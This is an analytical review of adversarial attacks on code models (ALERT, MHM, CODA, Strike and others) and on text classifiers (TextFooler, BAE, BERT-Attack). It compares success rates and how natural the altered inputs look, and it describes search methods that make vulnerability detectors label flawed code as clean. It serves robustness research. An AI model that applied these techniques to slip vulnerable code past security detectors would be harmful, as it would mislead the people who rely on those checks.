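ALERT makes new chromosomes in two ways. Crossover, which it uses 70% of the time, takes the first part of one chromosome and the rest of another. From the first two above it can make a version with both `result` and `dataSize`. Mutation, which it uses otherwise, replaces one name at random with another from the variable's list. The fitness of a chromosome is the fall in confidence that it causes,

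$$\text{fitness} = M(T)[y] - M(T')[y],$$

where $T$ is the original program and $T'$ the renamed one. After each round, ALERT keeps the fittest chromosomes and discards the rest.

Say a mutation changes `result` to `count`, and the confidence with `count` and `dataSize` is 0.48. The fitness is 0.32, and the detector labels a clean function vulnerable. The greedy search could not have found this pair because it had fixed `result` before it reached `dataLen`. If a program has only one variable, the greedy search has already tried every natural name, so the genetic algorithm cannot find anything new.

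This second stage can take a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues let it produce 64 new chromosomes per round, for ten rounds or five rounds per variable, whichever was more. A program with ten variables could therefore require up to 3,200 chromosomes.

### One real attack

Yang, Shi and He's code repository, *attack pretrain models of code*, contains the log of an attack on a CodeBERT vulnerability detector. The detector's confidence in the correct answer started at 0.599. ALERT lowered it to 0.502 by renaming `p` to `php`, then to 0.479 by renaming `extradata` to `extadata`, which changed the detector's answer. The attack took 148 queries.

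The repository also has a log of MHM attacking the same program with ALERT's list of names instead of its own. MHM also succeeded, but needed 26 rounds and 713 queries. It kept renaming the same variables, and in round 13 a change from `up` to `point` brought the confidence back to 0.597, almost where it had started.

Many of the names in these logs are not ones a programmer would choose. `extadata` looks like a typing error, and MHM's attempts included `vsoice`, `ittexacts` and `bitepexacting`, all from the list of supposedly natural names. This is probably because ALERT predicts names in fragments and never checks whether the assembled name is a word. Two logs for one program can't show how common such names are, but they show that the method does not exclude them.

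### The user study

Yang and colleagues asked four programmers who were not authors of the paper to judge the names. All four had a degree in computer science and at least four years of programming experience. Each rated the same 100 C snippets as altered by ALERT, by the original MHM, and by MHM-NS, a version of MHM restricted to ALERT's names. They saw the original code next to each altered version, with the changed variables highlighted, but did not know which attack had made the changes. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

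ALERT's average rating was 3.95, and MHM-NS scored slightly lower. The paper gives the original MHM's average as 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results section, without explaining the difference. ALERT leads the original MHM by at least 1.77 points, and all four participants rated ALERT higher.

The two versions of MHM search in the same way and differ only in the list of names they draw from, yet one was rated nearly as high as ALERT and the other far lower. The higher ratings must therefore come almost entirely from the list of names rather than from ALERT's search.

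A score of 3.95 is harder to interpret. The statement combines naturalness with preserved meaning, so a low rating could reflect a problem with either. Participants did not rate any unaltered code, which might also have scored below 5. They also saw the original name alongside the new one, so they could apply a stricter test than most code reviewers could.

The choice of snippets, however, probably favoured ALERT. Yang and colleagues used only snippets of up to 200 tokens that all three attacks had broken, and in which all three had changed at least one of the same variables. Programs that every attack can break probably need fewer and less strange changes than the rest. ALERT's examples did much worse in a later test by Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025, *Evaluate-and-Purify*), in which a language model gave them an average of 1.94 out of 5.

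### Success rates on three tasks

Yang and colleagues measured attack success on three tasks, each in a different programming language. Vulnerability detection involves predicting whether a C function from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU contains a security flaw. Clone detection involves predicting whether two Java methods do the same thing. Authorship attribution involves identifying which of 70 programmers wrote a Python program from Google's Code Jam competition.

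| Task | Victim model | Accuracy before the attack | MHM-NS | ALERT, greedy search only | Full ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 63.76% | 35.66% | 49.42% | 53.62% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 63.65% | 55.17% | 71.98% | 76.95% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.97% | 20.05% | 23.20% | 27.79% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 97.36% | 3.42% | 6.75% | 7.96% |
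| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 90.35% | 19.27% | 30.28% | 35.78% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 89.48% | 32.11% | 46.79% | 61.47% |

Natural names can fool these models, but how often they do depends heavily on the task. The vulnerability detectors were weak even before the attack, answering a yes-or-no question correctly for fewer than two in three functions. If their confidence was often as close to 0.50 as in the logged attack, a small change in confidence was enough to change the answer. The clone detectors were much more accurate and much harder to fool.

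The authorship results come from few programs. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 109, so one program changes a rate by almost one percentage point. ALERT's lead over MHM-NS on CodeBERT is 18 programs.

Most of ALERT's advantage over MHM-NS comes from its greedy search. Averaged over the tasks, the greedy search beat MHM-NS by 9.31 points on CodeBERT, and the genetic algorithm added another 4.76. On GraphCodeBERT, the greedy search led by 11.94 points and the genetic algorithm added 6.62.

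ALERT also used 49.62% fewer queries than MHM-NS, and its greedy search alone used 82.57% fewer. ALERT renamed a smaller share of the variables on all six victim models, which should make its examples slightly more natural, since each new name could strike a reader as odd.

Yang and colleagues stopped MHM-NS after 100 rounds, which may have limited its results. They chose that limit because, in a trial on 5% of the vulnerability test data, MHM-NS had found over 95% of its successes by then. They do not report the same check for the other two tasks. Still, ALERT got its better results with about half the queries, so a larger query budget can't explain its lead.

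### The lead over MHM is not the cost of naturalness

The paper's abstract reports that ALERT beats "the baseline" by an average of 14.07 points on CodeBERT and 18.56 on GraphCodeBERT. These figures don't show that an attack can use more natural names without losing success. A reader who knows that MHM uses random names could easily think they do, especially because the paper's summary of the experiment calls the baseline simply "the MHM".

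But the baseline is MHM-NS, which draws on ALERT's own list of names. Yang and colleagues restricted it this way because they think adversarial examples should look natural, and that is a fair choice for comparing two natural attacks. Both attacks had the same candidate names and differed in how they searched them, so ALERT's gains of 14.07 and 18.56 points come from better search.

To measure how much naturalness reduces attack success, an experimenter has to change only the pool of candidate names. The averages for CodeBERT show that this comparison is missing.

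| Search method | Any name | ALERT's names |
|---|---|---|
| MHM's | not reported | 24.99% |
| ALERT's | not reported | 39.06% |

ALERT's lead is the difference between the two figures in the right-hand column. The loss in attack success due to naturalness would be the difference between the two columns in either row, but it can't be calculated here because the left-hand column is empty.

Yang and colleagues must have run the original MHM on at least some of the C programs, because their user study includes its output. They compared how natural MHM's names looked when drawn from random and from natural lists, but published a success rate only for the natural list. Zhang and colleagues' own rates of 71.3% and 92.1% can't replace the missing rate, because they come from other models and another task. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) later compared the two attacks directly in *An Extensive Study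 on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* and found average success rates of 57.83% for MHM with random names and 20.32% for ALERT.

Even a complete table would not fit the subset inequality exactly, because the larger pool would lack some of ALERT's names. ALERT makes up names such as `extadata`, which a fixed list of existing names is unlikely to include. A clean test would run one search method on a large list of names, then run it again with the unnatural names removed.

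### Training on ALERT's examples

Yang and colleagues also used ALERT to try to make the models more robust. They ran it on the training data and added at most one altered version of each program to the training set. The added version was the first successful adversarial example or, if the attack failed, the version that lowered the model's confidence most. They then fine-tuned the models on the enlarged set.

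The retrained models correctly classified most of the adversarial examples from the main experiment, all of which the original models had got wrong. On average, CodeBERT got 87.59% of ALERT's examples right and GraphCodeBERT 92.32%. For the examples from MHM-NS, the averages were 67.89% and 75.93%. The gap was widest for GraphCodeBERT on clone detection, where it got 91.70% of ALERT's examples right but only 48.28% of those from MHM-NS. Both attacks had used the same names, so the model had probably learned to handle the kind of changes that ALERT's search tends to pick.

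These figures overstate the protection, because the examples were made to fool the old models, and a real attacker would search again for names that fool the new ones. Zhang and colleagues had already run that harder test for MHM. They added 2,000 adversarial examples to the training data, trained new models from scratch and attacked those. MHM's success rate fell from 71.3% to 46.4% on one network and from 92.1% to 54.7% on the other, so the attack still worked on about half the programs.

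*A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested the retrained CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had released, using MHM without requiring natural names. The attack succeeded on 28.17% of inputs in clone detection and 43.26% in authorship attribution, both lower than in the paper's tests of the original models. In vulnerability detection it succeeded on 92.23%, which was higher than before the retraining. Training on natural names did not protect the vulnerability detector from an attack without that restriction, even though the retrained detector had classified 88.11% of ALERT's old examples correctly.

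## Experiments on code models: natural names against random names

Du and colleagues ran the comparison that was missing from the ALERT paper. They tested five attacks on the same victim models and programs, including MHM with its own random names and ALERT, which chooses variable names to fit the code. Random names produced a much higher attack success rate. How much of that gap is due to naturalness depends on which attacks one compares and how reliable the victim model was before the attack.

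### Five attacks on the same programs

Du and colleagues fine-tuned three public language models for code, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, on three tasks in Java. For clone detection they used the same selection of method pairs as Yang and colleagues. For vulnerability detection they used the OWASP Benchmark, a suite of test programs for evaluating security tools. The third task was summarisation, in which the model writes a short English description of a method. They took 4,000 programs per task, skipped any that the model already got wrong, and sent over 100 million queries in all.

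Besides MHM and ALERT, they tested three attacks:

- WIR-Random ranks identifiers by importance with a placeholder, as ALERT does, and then tries random names for each in turn.
- ACCENT lists the names with the highest embedding similarity to the original name, and chooses among them by their effect on the victim's score.
- StyleTransfer renames nothing. It combines eight rewrites from earlier attacks, such as swapping `for` and `while` loops, adding a log statement or inserting code that never runs.

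All the renaming attacks worked with 30 candidate names at a time. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Task | Victim model | MHM | WIR-Random | ACCENT | ALERT | StyleTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 47.13 | 35.00 | 21.58 | 14.48 | 0.42 |
| Clone detection | CodeGPT | 43.90 | 35.43 | 23.55 | 6.59 | 0.27 |
| Clone detection | PLBART | 45.89 | 30.23 | 51.64 | 9.10 | 0.68 |
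| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 57.12 | 18.17 | 31.10 | 4.23 | 21.97 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeGPT | 29.68 | 13.11 | 24.95 | 4.75 | 9.04 |
| Vulnerability detection | PLBART | 25.09 | 22.23 | 35.07 | 17.28 | 25.58 |
| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 93.80 | 79.84 | 64.85 | 48.58 | 29.97 |
| Summarisation | CodeGPT | 87.11 | 52.90 | 21.17 | 23.50 | 6.71 |
| Summarisation | PLBART | 90.76 | 62.00 | 53.73 | 54.37 | 14.45 |
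| Average success | | 57.83 | 38.77 | 36.40 | 20.32 | 12.12 |
| Average queries | | 1,614 | 213 | 160 | 1,946 | 446 |

MHM beat ALERT on every model and task, by 37.51 points on average. StyleTransfer hardly affected the clone detectors. Du and colleagues suspect that clone pairs in the training data often differ in the same ways that StyleTransfer changes code, so the models had learned to ignore those differences.

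The summarisation results are the hardest to interpret. A summary has no single correct wording, so Du and colleagues counted a success when the model's BLEU-4 score fell to zero, meaning its summary no longer shared any run of four words with a human-written one. The scores were only 15 to 19 out of 100 before the attack, so a small drop was enough. Du and colleagues also mention an argument from ACCENT's developers that very different names should produce a different summary. If they are right, some of the random-name successes are not valid adversarial examples.

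Without summarisation, the averages are 41.47% for MHM, 31.32% for ACCENT, 25.70% for WIR-Random, 9.66% for StyleTransfer and 9.41% for ALERT. ALERT's average is still far below those of the other renaming attacks, but ACCENT's is now higher than WIR-Random's.

### Four measures of quality

Du and colleagues compared the quality of the altered programs with four measures:

- the share of identifiers that the attack changed
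- the share of all tokens that it changed
- the embedding similarity between the original and the altered program, using CodeBERT
- the edit distance, in single characters, between the two

MHM and WIR-Random, which use random names, made the largest changes to the code and had the lowest similarity to the original. On average, ALERT did best on every measure except the share of tokens changed, where ACCENT did best. Du and colleagues concluded that more effective attacks produce less natural code. They suggested that strange names may work because they make the code unlike what the model was trained on.

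All four measures compare the altered program with the original, so they do not measure whether it looks natural. For example, ALERT's `extadata` is one character away from `extradata` and `queue` is four edits away from `buffer`, but `queue` is the better name. The embedding measure also favours ALERT, because ALERT chooses its names using CodeBERT embeddings.

The share of changed identifiers has another problem, because the published figures seem to count programs that the attack failed to break as having no changes. On a second vulnerability dataset, the Java part of the Juliet test suite, ALERT succeeded on 0.14% of programs and changed 0.05% of identifiers. If the second figure covered only the successful examples, those programs would need to contain about 2,000 identifiers for each one that ALERT changed. An attack that succeeds more often will therefore score worse on this measure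 even if it changes no more names per program. Edit distance and embedding similarity don't depend on the success rate in this way, so they are better evidence for the trade-off.

### Is it the names or the search?

The gap of 37.51 points between MHM and ALERT does not cleanly measure how much natural names reduce attack success, because the two attacks also differ in their search method. But that difference should have helped ALERT, which did better on all six victim models when Yang and colleagues gave both attacks the same natural names. MHM's lead in the later experiment must therefore have some other cause, and the names are the obvious candidate.

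Results from the two papers give a rough version of the missing test. On CodeBERT clone detection, MHM succeeded on 20.05% of inputs with ALERT's names in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and on 47.13% with random names in Du and colleagues'. Both teams used the same data and let MHM run for 100 rounds with 30 names each. The difference suggests that natural names lower MHM's success by about 27 points, but each team had fine-tuned its own copy of CodeBERT. ALERT's success rate was 27.79% on Yang and colleagues' copy and 14.48% on Du and colleagues', so natural names may have been less effective against the latter. If so, the true drop for that copy would be more than 27 points.

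WIR-Random and ALERT, tested in the same experiment, are closer to a matched pair. Both replace names one at a time in order of importance, and ALERT adds a genetic algorithm if that fails. WIR-Random had the higher success rate in all nine cases, by 4.95 to 31.26 percentage points, with an average of 18.45. ALERT used about nine times as many queries, partly because it failed more often and an attack stops once it succeeds, but it still had more chances to find a name that worked. The gap would probably have been wider if both attacks had searched equally.

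WIR-Random's lead over ALERT may be exaggerated, because ALERT as published renames only local variables, whereas Du and colleagues' tests also let WIR-Random rename the method itself. When they let WIR-Random change up to three identifiers, chosen only from the method name and parameters, it succeeded on 80.81% of summarisation inputs. This is not surprising, since a method's name often summarises what it does. The same restricted attack succeeded on only 9.91% of inputs in clone detection and 5.70% in vulnerability detection, so the classification results should be less affected. In classification, WIR-Random led ALERT by an average of 16.29 points.

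ACCENT fits the trade-off less well. It only uses names similar to the original, and its programs stayed closer to the originals than WIR-Random's did. Yet it was only 2.37 points behind WIR-Random overall, used a quarter fewer queries, and was ahead in all three vulnerability tests. On PLBART it also beat MHM in both classification tasks. These results show that an attack with a limit on names can beat one without, and that the loss depends on the limit. They don't rule out that using similar names lowers attack success, because ACCENT also searches differently from the other two attacks. ALERT requires names that fit the surrounding code as well as resemble the original, which may be stricter than requiring similarity alone.

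### The victim's own accuracy

ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT vulnerability detectors varies widely between papers. Yang and colleagues reported 53.62%, Duan and colleagues 50.49%, and Du and colleagues 4.23%.

Yang and colleagues trained their detector on real C functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, and it classified 63.76% of the test functions correctly. Du and colleagues' detector classified 98.70% of the OWASP programs correctly, but those programs were written for testing and probably contain more regular patterns than the C functions.

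Suppose, as a simplification, that a detector classifies some inputs reliably and guesses the rest with even odds. A detector with 63.76% accuracy would classify about 28% of inputs reliably and guess the other 72%, half of them correctly, so about 57% of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. For a detector with 98.70% accuracy, the share would be 1.3%. An attack success rate counts every correct answer that changes, including lucky guesses, and a small change to the input is presumably enough to change the answer of a model that is close to guessing.

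*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023) introduced an attack called CODA and compared it with ALERT and with CARROT, another attack that uses random names. The table lists the paper's results for CodeBERT in order of accuracy, with Du and colleagues' OWASP result in the last row.

| Task | CodeBERT's accuracy | Random names | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection (FFmpeg, QEMU) | 63.76% | 33.72% (CARROT) | 53.62% |
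| Predicting the type of defect | 84.37% | 71.59% (CARROT) | 65.15% |
| Authorship attribution | 90.35% | 44.44% (CARROT) | 35.78% |
| Clone detection | 96.97% | 20.78% (CARROT) | 27.79% |
| Identifying the programming exercise | 98.18% | 44.15% (CARROT) | 10.04% |
| Vulnerability detection (OWASP) | 98.70% | 57.12% (MHM) | 4.23% |

The ALERT figures for vulnerability detection, authorship attribution and clone detection are identical to those Yang and colleagues reported, so they may not be new measurements.

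ALERT generally does worse against more accurate models, but the random-name attacks do not. ALERT beats random names by about 20 points on the least accurate model and loses by 34 and 53 points on the two most accurate. This matches what Stutz, Hein and Schiele found for images, where more accurate models had fewer realistic adversarial examples but about as many unrealistic ones. If the same holds for code, requiring natural names will reduce attack success more on more accurate models.

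Model accuracy alone can't explain the results, because these tasks also differ in programming language and number of possible answers. ALERT beat CARROT in clone detection, where CodeBERT was 96.97% accurate. PLBART was the most accurate model on OWASP, at 99.52%, yet ALERT succeeded against it four times as often as against CodeBERT. The paper attributes ALERT's wins over CARROT to a more thorough search, since ALERT queried the victim model more often.

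### Better ways to find natural names

If random names succeed more often mainly because natural ones are harder to search, a better search should close the gap. BeamAttack, by Du and colleagues, provides some evidence on this. They had noticed that success depends on the type of statement containing the renamed identifier. With three changes, MHM succeeded on 21.07% of vulnerability inputs when it renamed identifiers in `if` statements, but only 7.37% for those in `throw` statements. BeamAttack therefore starts with identifiers in the most promising type of statement. At each step it keeps the best two to five partly renamed programs, whereas a greedy search keeps one. Like ALERT, it gets its candidate names from CodeBERT.

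BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 tests, which covered three models and two datasets for each task, and used about 12% fewer queries on average. But it still succeeded much less often than MHM, which uses random names. Against CodeBERT, the success rate in clone detection was 14.48% for ALERT, 22.43% for BeamAttack and 47.13% for MHM. In vulnerability detection, the rates were 4.23%, 5.04% and 57.12%. BeamAttack also changed a smaller share of identifiers than ALERT, although that share tends to rise with success.

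Some of its names are doubtful, however. In one attack, BeamAttack changed `cookies` to `Cooks`, `foundit` to `foundait` and `doSomething` to `runNothing`.

*Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (Huang, Sun and Yan, 2025) introduced ITGen, a more recent method that tries to learn from failed attempts. It represents each altered program as a string of bits and uses Bayesian optimisation to predict which version to try next. Its success rate was on average 47.98% higher than ALERT's and 69.70% higher than BeamAttack's. These gains are relative, so a rise from 10% to about 15% would be a gain of about 48%.

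The two gains also suggest that BeamAttack did worse than ALERT in these tests, the opposite of what Du and colleagues found. Duan and colleagues' results for CodeGPT agree with ITGen's. BeamAttack succeeded on 9.62% of inputs in clone detection and 29.37% in summarisation, while ALERT succeeded on 12.49% and 39.91%. Differences of a few points between attacks that substitute similar names may therefore depend as much on the experimental set-up as on the search method.

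The choice of natural names may matter more. Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that ALERT's short list of names limits its success. Their nearest-neighbour search attack, RNNS, collects all the variable names in a dataset of real code and searches them in the direction that has so far lowered the victim model's confidence. A new name must have an embedding similarity above 0.85 to the original and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters. RNNS had a higher success rate than both MHM and ALERT on all 18 victim models. MHM could use much stranger names, but it sampled them at random instead of using earlier results to guide its search.

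CODA takes new variable names from similar training programs for which the victim model correctly gives a different answer, starting with the names closest in meaning to the originals. For example, if the model classifies a function as vulnerable, CODA borrows names from similar functions classified as clean. With renaming alone, CODA succeeded against CodeBERT on an average of 62.73% of inputs across five tasks, compared with 38.48% for ALERT. CODA has an advantage, though, because it requires access to the victim's training data and uses it to choose names.

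### Changing more than the names

The full version of CODA also changes the program's structure, using 20 rules such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. It chooses changes that make the program more like the borrowed examples. Adding structural changes to renaming raised CODA's average success on CodeBERT from 62.73% to 73.04%. Structural changes alone succeeded 35.14% of the time.

Four programmers rated 450 pairs of original and altered programs for naturalness without knowing which attack had produced them. CODA and ALERT both scored around 4.50 out of 5, and CARROT scored 2.94. CODA nearly doubled ALERT's success on CodeBERT with no loss of naturalness by these ratings. Requiring naturalness may still lower attack success, because nobody ran CODA's search with unnatural names and rewrites for comparison. CODA has a larger candidate pool than ALERT, so its maximum success rate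 could be higher even if both accept only natural changes.

The attack in *NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) leaves all existing names unchanged. It makes vulnerable functions look clean to detectors that analyse a program as a graph of its parts and their connections, by reversing conditions, splitting long calculations into steps and converting between types of loop. The attacker sees only the detector's label, without a confidence score, so the attack generates many versions of each function and counts as a success if the detector labels any of them clean.

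Against three detectors built on graph neural networks, it succeeded on 33.33% to 53.04% of the vulnerable functions they had originally caught. The rate was 13.48% for UniXcoder, a language model that also learned from program structure, and about 2% for LineVul, which reads code only as text. Rath and colleagues tested UniXcoder and LineVul on a different dataset from the others, so the type of model may not explain the whole difference. Still, structural rewrites would plausibly affect graph-based detectors most, just as renaming affects models that depend on names.

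All the altered functions from the FFmpeg and QEMU dataset compiled, and the researchers checked 100 altered files by hand and found no change in behaviour. They also showed examples of the rewrites to ten people with a background in computing, all of whom considered them natural. Four said they wouldn't split conditions or convert `while` loops to `for` loops in this way themselves, but had seen others do it. Each example was only a few lines long and showed a single rewrite. The attack could combine rewrites and doubled the number of lines on average, so its full output may look less natural than the examples.

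### Strike

Duan and colleagues' 2026 attack, Strike, uses a language model to write the structural changes. It makes them in three stages, and stops as soon as the victim gives a wrong answer:

1. It inserts lines that have no effect on the result but look like a developer's temporary checks.
2. It rewrites loops and conditions in an equivalent form.
3. It reorders statements that do not depend on each other.

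If the victim model's output is still correct, Strike renames identifiers. It collects names from programs very unlike the one under attack, but keeps only the 30 names most similar to each original identifier.

Averaged over CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5, Strike succeeded on 35.50% of inputs in clone detection, 98.54% in vulnerability detection and 73.51% in summarisation. CODA, the strongest competitor in both classification tasks, reached 24.55% in clone detection and 93.32% in vulnerability detection. The vulnerability results are less impressive because the three detectors were only 63.62% to 65.23% accurate. Strike changed CodeBERT's answer on 99.23% of the vulnerable functions and 98.50% of the clean ones that CodeBERT had classified correctly. Clone detection is a better test, since all three models were over 96% accurate.

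Duan and colleagues also measured how much each part of the attack contributed. The table gives average success over the three tasks.

| Victim model | Full Strike | Without structural changes | Without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 76.95% | 63.04% | 28.89% |
| CodeGPT | 65.86% | 53.23% | 29.31% |
| CodeT5 | 64.74% | 48.38% | 37.52% |

Removing the name changes hurts the attack much more than removing the structural changes, as it did for CODA. The victim models therefore still rely heavily on names, and an attacker who can't change them loses at least 27 points. However, this loss comes from giving up a whole type of change. It is little evidence about the effect of naturalness, because all the versions of Strike that Duan and colleagues tested favour natural names.

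Structural changes are riskier than renaming because they can alter what a program does. Strike rejects changes that fail a set of automatic checks, and Duan and colleagues also compiled and ran the vulnerability programs before and after the attack. They got a usable result for about 88%. Of these, 98.39% to 98.78% behaved as before, meaning that a vulnerable program still failed in the same way and a clean one still gave the same output. If only those programs count, Strike's success rate is 96.35% to 97.62%. They could not run the programs for clone detection and summarisation because those data consist of isolated methods.

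Duan and colleagues say they used the C part of the Juliet test suite for their vulnerability data, but the numbers of training and test functions, and CodeBERT's accuracy of 63.76%, are identical to those for the FFmpeg and QEMU data in the ALERT paper. This match is unexplained. It matters which dataset they used because the execution checks depend on having complete Juliet programs.

Duan and colleagues asked 12 people, each with at least a master's degree in computer science and more than five years of programming experience, to rate the same 330 pairs of original and altered code without knowing which attack had made the changes. They rated each pair for naturalness, meaning how well the changes fitted the code and looked like a developer's work, and for similarity to the original. Strike's naturalness ratings were mostly near the top of the five-point scale, and its similarity ratings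 were about the same as those of ALERT and BeamAttack. The raters' agreement was 0.679 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

These results conflict with two earlier papers. CODA scored lower than the other attacks on both questions, although the four programmers in its own study had rated it as highly as ALERT. Rath and colleagues had avoided inserting code with no effect because they considered it easy for people and analysis tools to spot. Strike's inserted lines may look more convincing because a language model wrote them to fit the surrounding code, but an analysis tool could still flag a calculation whose result the program never uses. The 12 raters saw only successful attacks, always next to the original, and no attack in the study used random names. We can therefore use their ratings to compare Strike with other attacks that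 aim to look natural, but not with unaltered code or with an attack like MHM.

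## Experiments on text classifiers: tightening the limits on word substitution

Unlike a new variable name, a new word can change a text's meaning, and it can also be ungrammatical or out of place. Limits on word substitution therefore have to keep adversarial examples valid as well as natural, and attack success depends heavily on how strict the limits are. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits until readers agreed that the meaning was preserved, attack success fell by more than 70 percentage points.

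### How a synonym attack works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, the attack that Morris and colleagues later tightened. The attacker sees only the victim model's label and confidence scores. TextFooler works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and takes the fall in the victim's confidence as the word's importance, much as ALERT does with a placeholder. If the deletion alone changes the label, the word gets a higher score.
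2. It sorts the words by importance and drops function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 substitutes with the highest embedding similarity. The embeddings come from a set that its makers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
4. It keeps only substitutes with the same part of speech.
5. It puts each one into the text and compares the result with the original, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a passage into a single vector. It rejects any substitute that lowers the similarity too far.
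6. If a remaining substitute changes the victim's answer, TextFooler picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers confidence most and moves on to the next word.

One negative film review read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the victim model classified the review as positive.

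TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. On IMDB reviews, which are longer, it cut accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words.

Human judges rated the grammar of altered film reviews 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals, and assigned the same label to both versions 92% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also ran the attack without step 5, the sentence filter, which gives an early measurement of how much one constraint reduces attack success. Converted into attack success rates, their results show that the filter lowered success by 6.2 points on short film reviews and 2.6 on IMDB. On MNLI and SNLI, two collections of sentence pairs where the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, it lowered success by 2.0 and 0.4 points. The filter did remove some bad choices. In the phrase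 "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler changed "place" to "spot" with the filter and to "mise" without it. But a loose filter removes few of the candidates that work, so a small loss is to be expected.

### Substitutes from a masked language model

TextFooler uses the same list of substitutes for a word whatever the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, point out that this can replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor". Their attack masks the word and uses BERT to predict a replacement. BERT was trained to predict masked words from their context, so its suggestions usually suit the sentence.

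The substitutes may not preserve the original meaning, though. If "good" is removed from "the food was good", "bad" fits the gap just as well. BAE therefore also checks part of speech and requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the complete sentence, with the word under attack left in place, and BERT lists the most probable words for each position. Because the input includes the original word, the suggestions should stay closer to it. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", nothing in the rest of the sentence would make "cat" more probable than "dog". For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

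Garg and Ramakrishnan compared BAE with TextFooler on seven datasets. When BAE could only replace words, it fooled BERT less often than TextFooler on six of them. On short film reviews, BAE succeeded about 48% of the time and TextFooler about 64%. Three annotators rated how grammatical the texts were and how likely they were to come from the original data. On one dataset, BAE's texts scored 3.91, TextFooler's 3.17 and unaltered texts 4.26.

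This apparent trade-off between success and naturalness disappears with weaker victim models. Against two older kinds of network, BAE's replacements beat TextFooler in 13 of 14 tests. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BERT classifiers resist BAE because they started from the same model that BAE uses to generate replacements. A word that BERT rates as likely in a sentence may hardly change how a BERT classifier represents that sentence.

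BAE can also insert words. When it both replaced and inserted words, its success rate on short film reviews rose to about 77%, while its naturalness rating on the dataset above fell only from 3.91 to 3.71. Having more fairly natural changes to choose from made up for the much stricter limits on word choice, as structural rewrites did for code.

Li and colleagues found no trade-off between naturalness and attack success when they compared BERT-Attack with TextFooler. On IMDB, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler, while changing fewer words and using less than half the queries. They also tested a version of BERT-Attack that skips words to which BERT gives a low probability. This naturalness constraint, the only change to the attack, lowered its success by 1.1 points.

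In human ratings of BERT-Attack's examples on MNLI, grammar scores fell from 4.0 to 3.6, and the share of pairs that people labelled correctly fell from 90% to 70%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in correct labels to the many words that the two sentences of a pair share, since replacing one of them can obscure how the sentences relate. They also admit that some of BERT's suggestions are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it.

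### The same search under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues doubted the favourable ratings of earlier attacks because of the questions raters had been asked. People tend to call two passages "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meaning has changed. For their own survey, Morris and colleagues had ten online workers rate each pair of passages from 1 to 5 on how much they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning".

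TextFooler's examples scored 3.28 on average and GeneticAttack's 2.70, on a scale where 3 meant "not sure". In one review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well have judged the altered review negative too.

To find better limits, Morris and colleagues first showed people pairs of words and asked whether one could replace the other without changing a sentence's meaning. From the answers, they chose a minimum word similarity of 0.9. TextFooler's minimum was much lower, at 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues or 0.5 according to Morris and colleagues. Morris and colleagues then generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity between 0.95 and 0.99, asked people to rate them, and chose 0.98. At that level, people agreed on average that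 the meaning was intact.

They also added LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, and rejected any change that introduced an error it could detect. They kept TextFooler's greedy search. The table compares the original attack with this adjusted version, both run against BERT.

| Dataset | Success, original | Success, adjusted | Drop in points | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, adjusted |
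|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 | not rated | not rated |

This is the cleanest measurement of how much naturalness reduces attack success in text, because the search method stayed the same and people set the limits. It has two small flaws. The adjusted attack uses a different sentence encoder, so its threshold of 0.98 isn't on the same scale as TextFooler's. The original success rates on the three review datasets also exactly match those calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so they may come from the earlier experiment. But when Morris and colleagues ran both versions in the same software, the drop in success on short film reviews was even larger,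 at 80.5 points.

Of ten published attempts picked at random from the short film reviews, the original TextFooler succeeded on nine and the adjusted version on one. The adjusted version's success was on a review praising a film's "clever bits", where it changed "bits" to "traits". The original had changed "bits" to "smithereens".

The altered reviews also became harder to spot. When people were asked whether a review was real or computer-altered, they were right 69.2% of the time with the original attack and 58.8% with the adjusted one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

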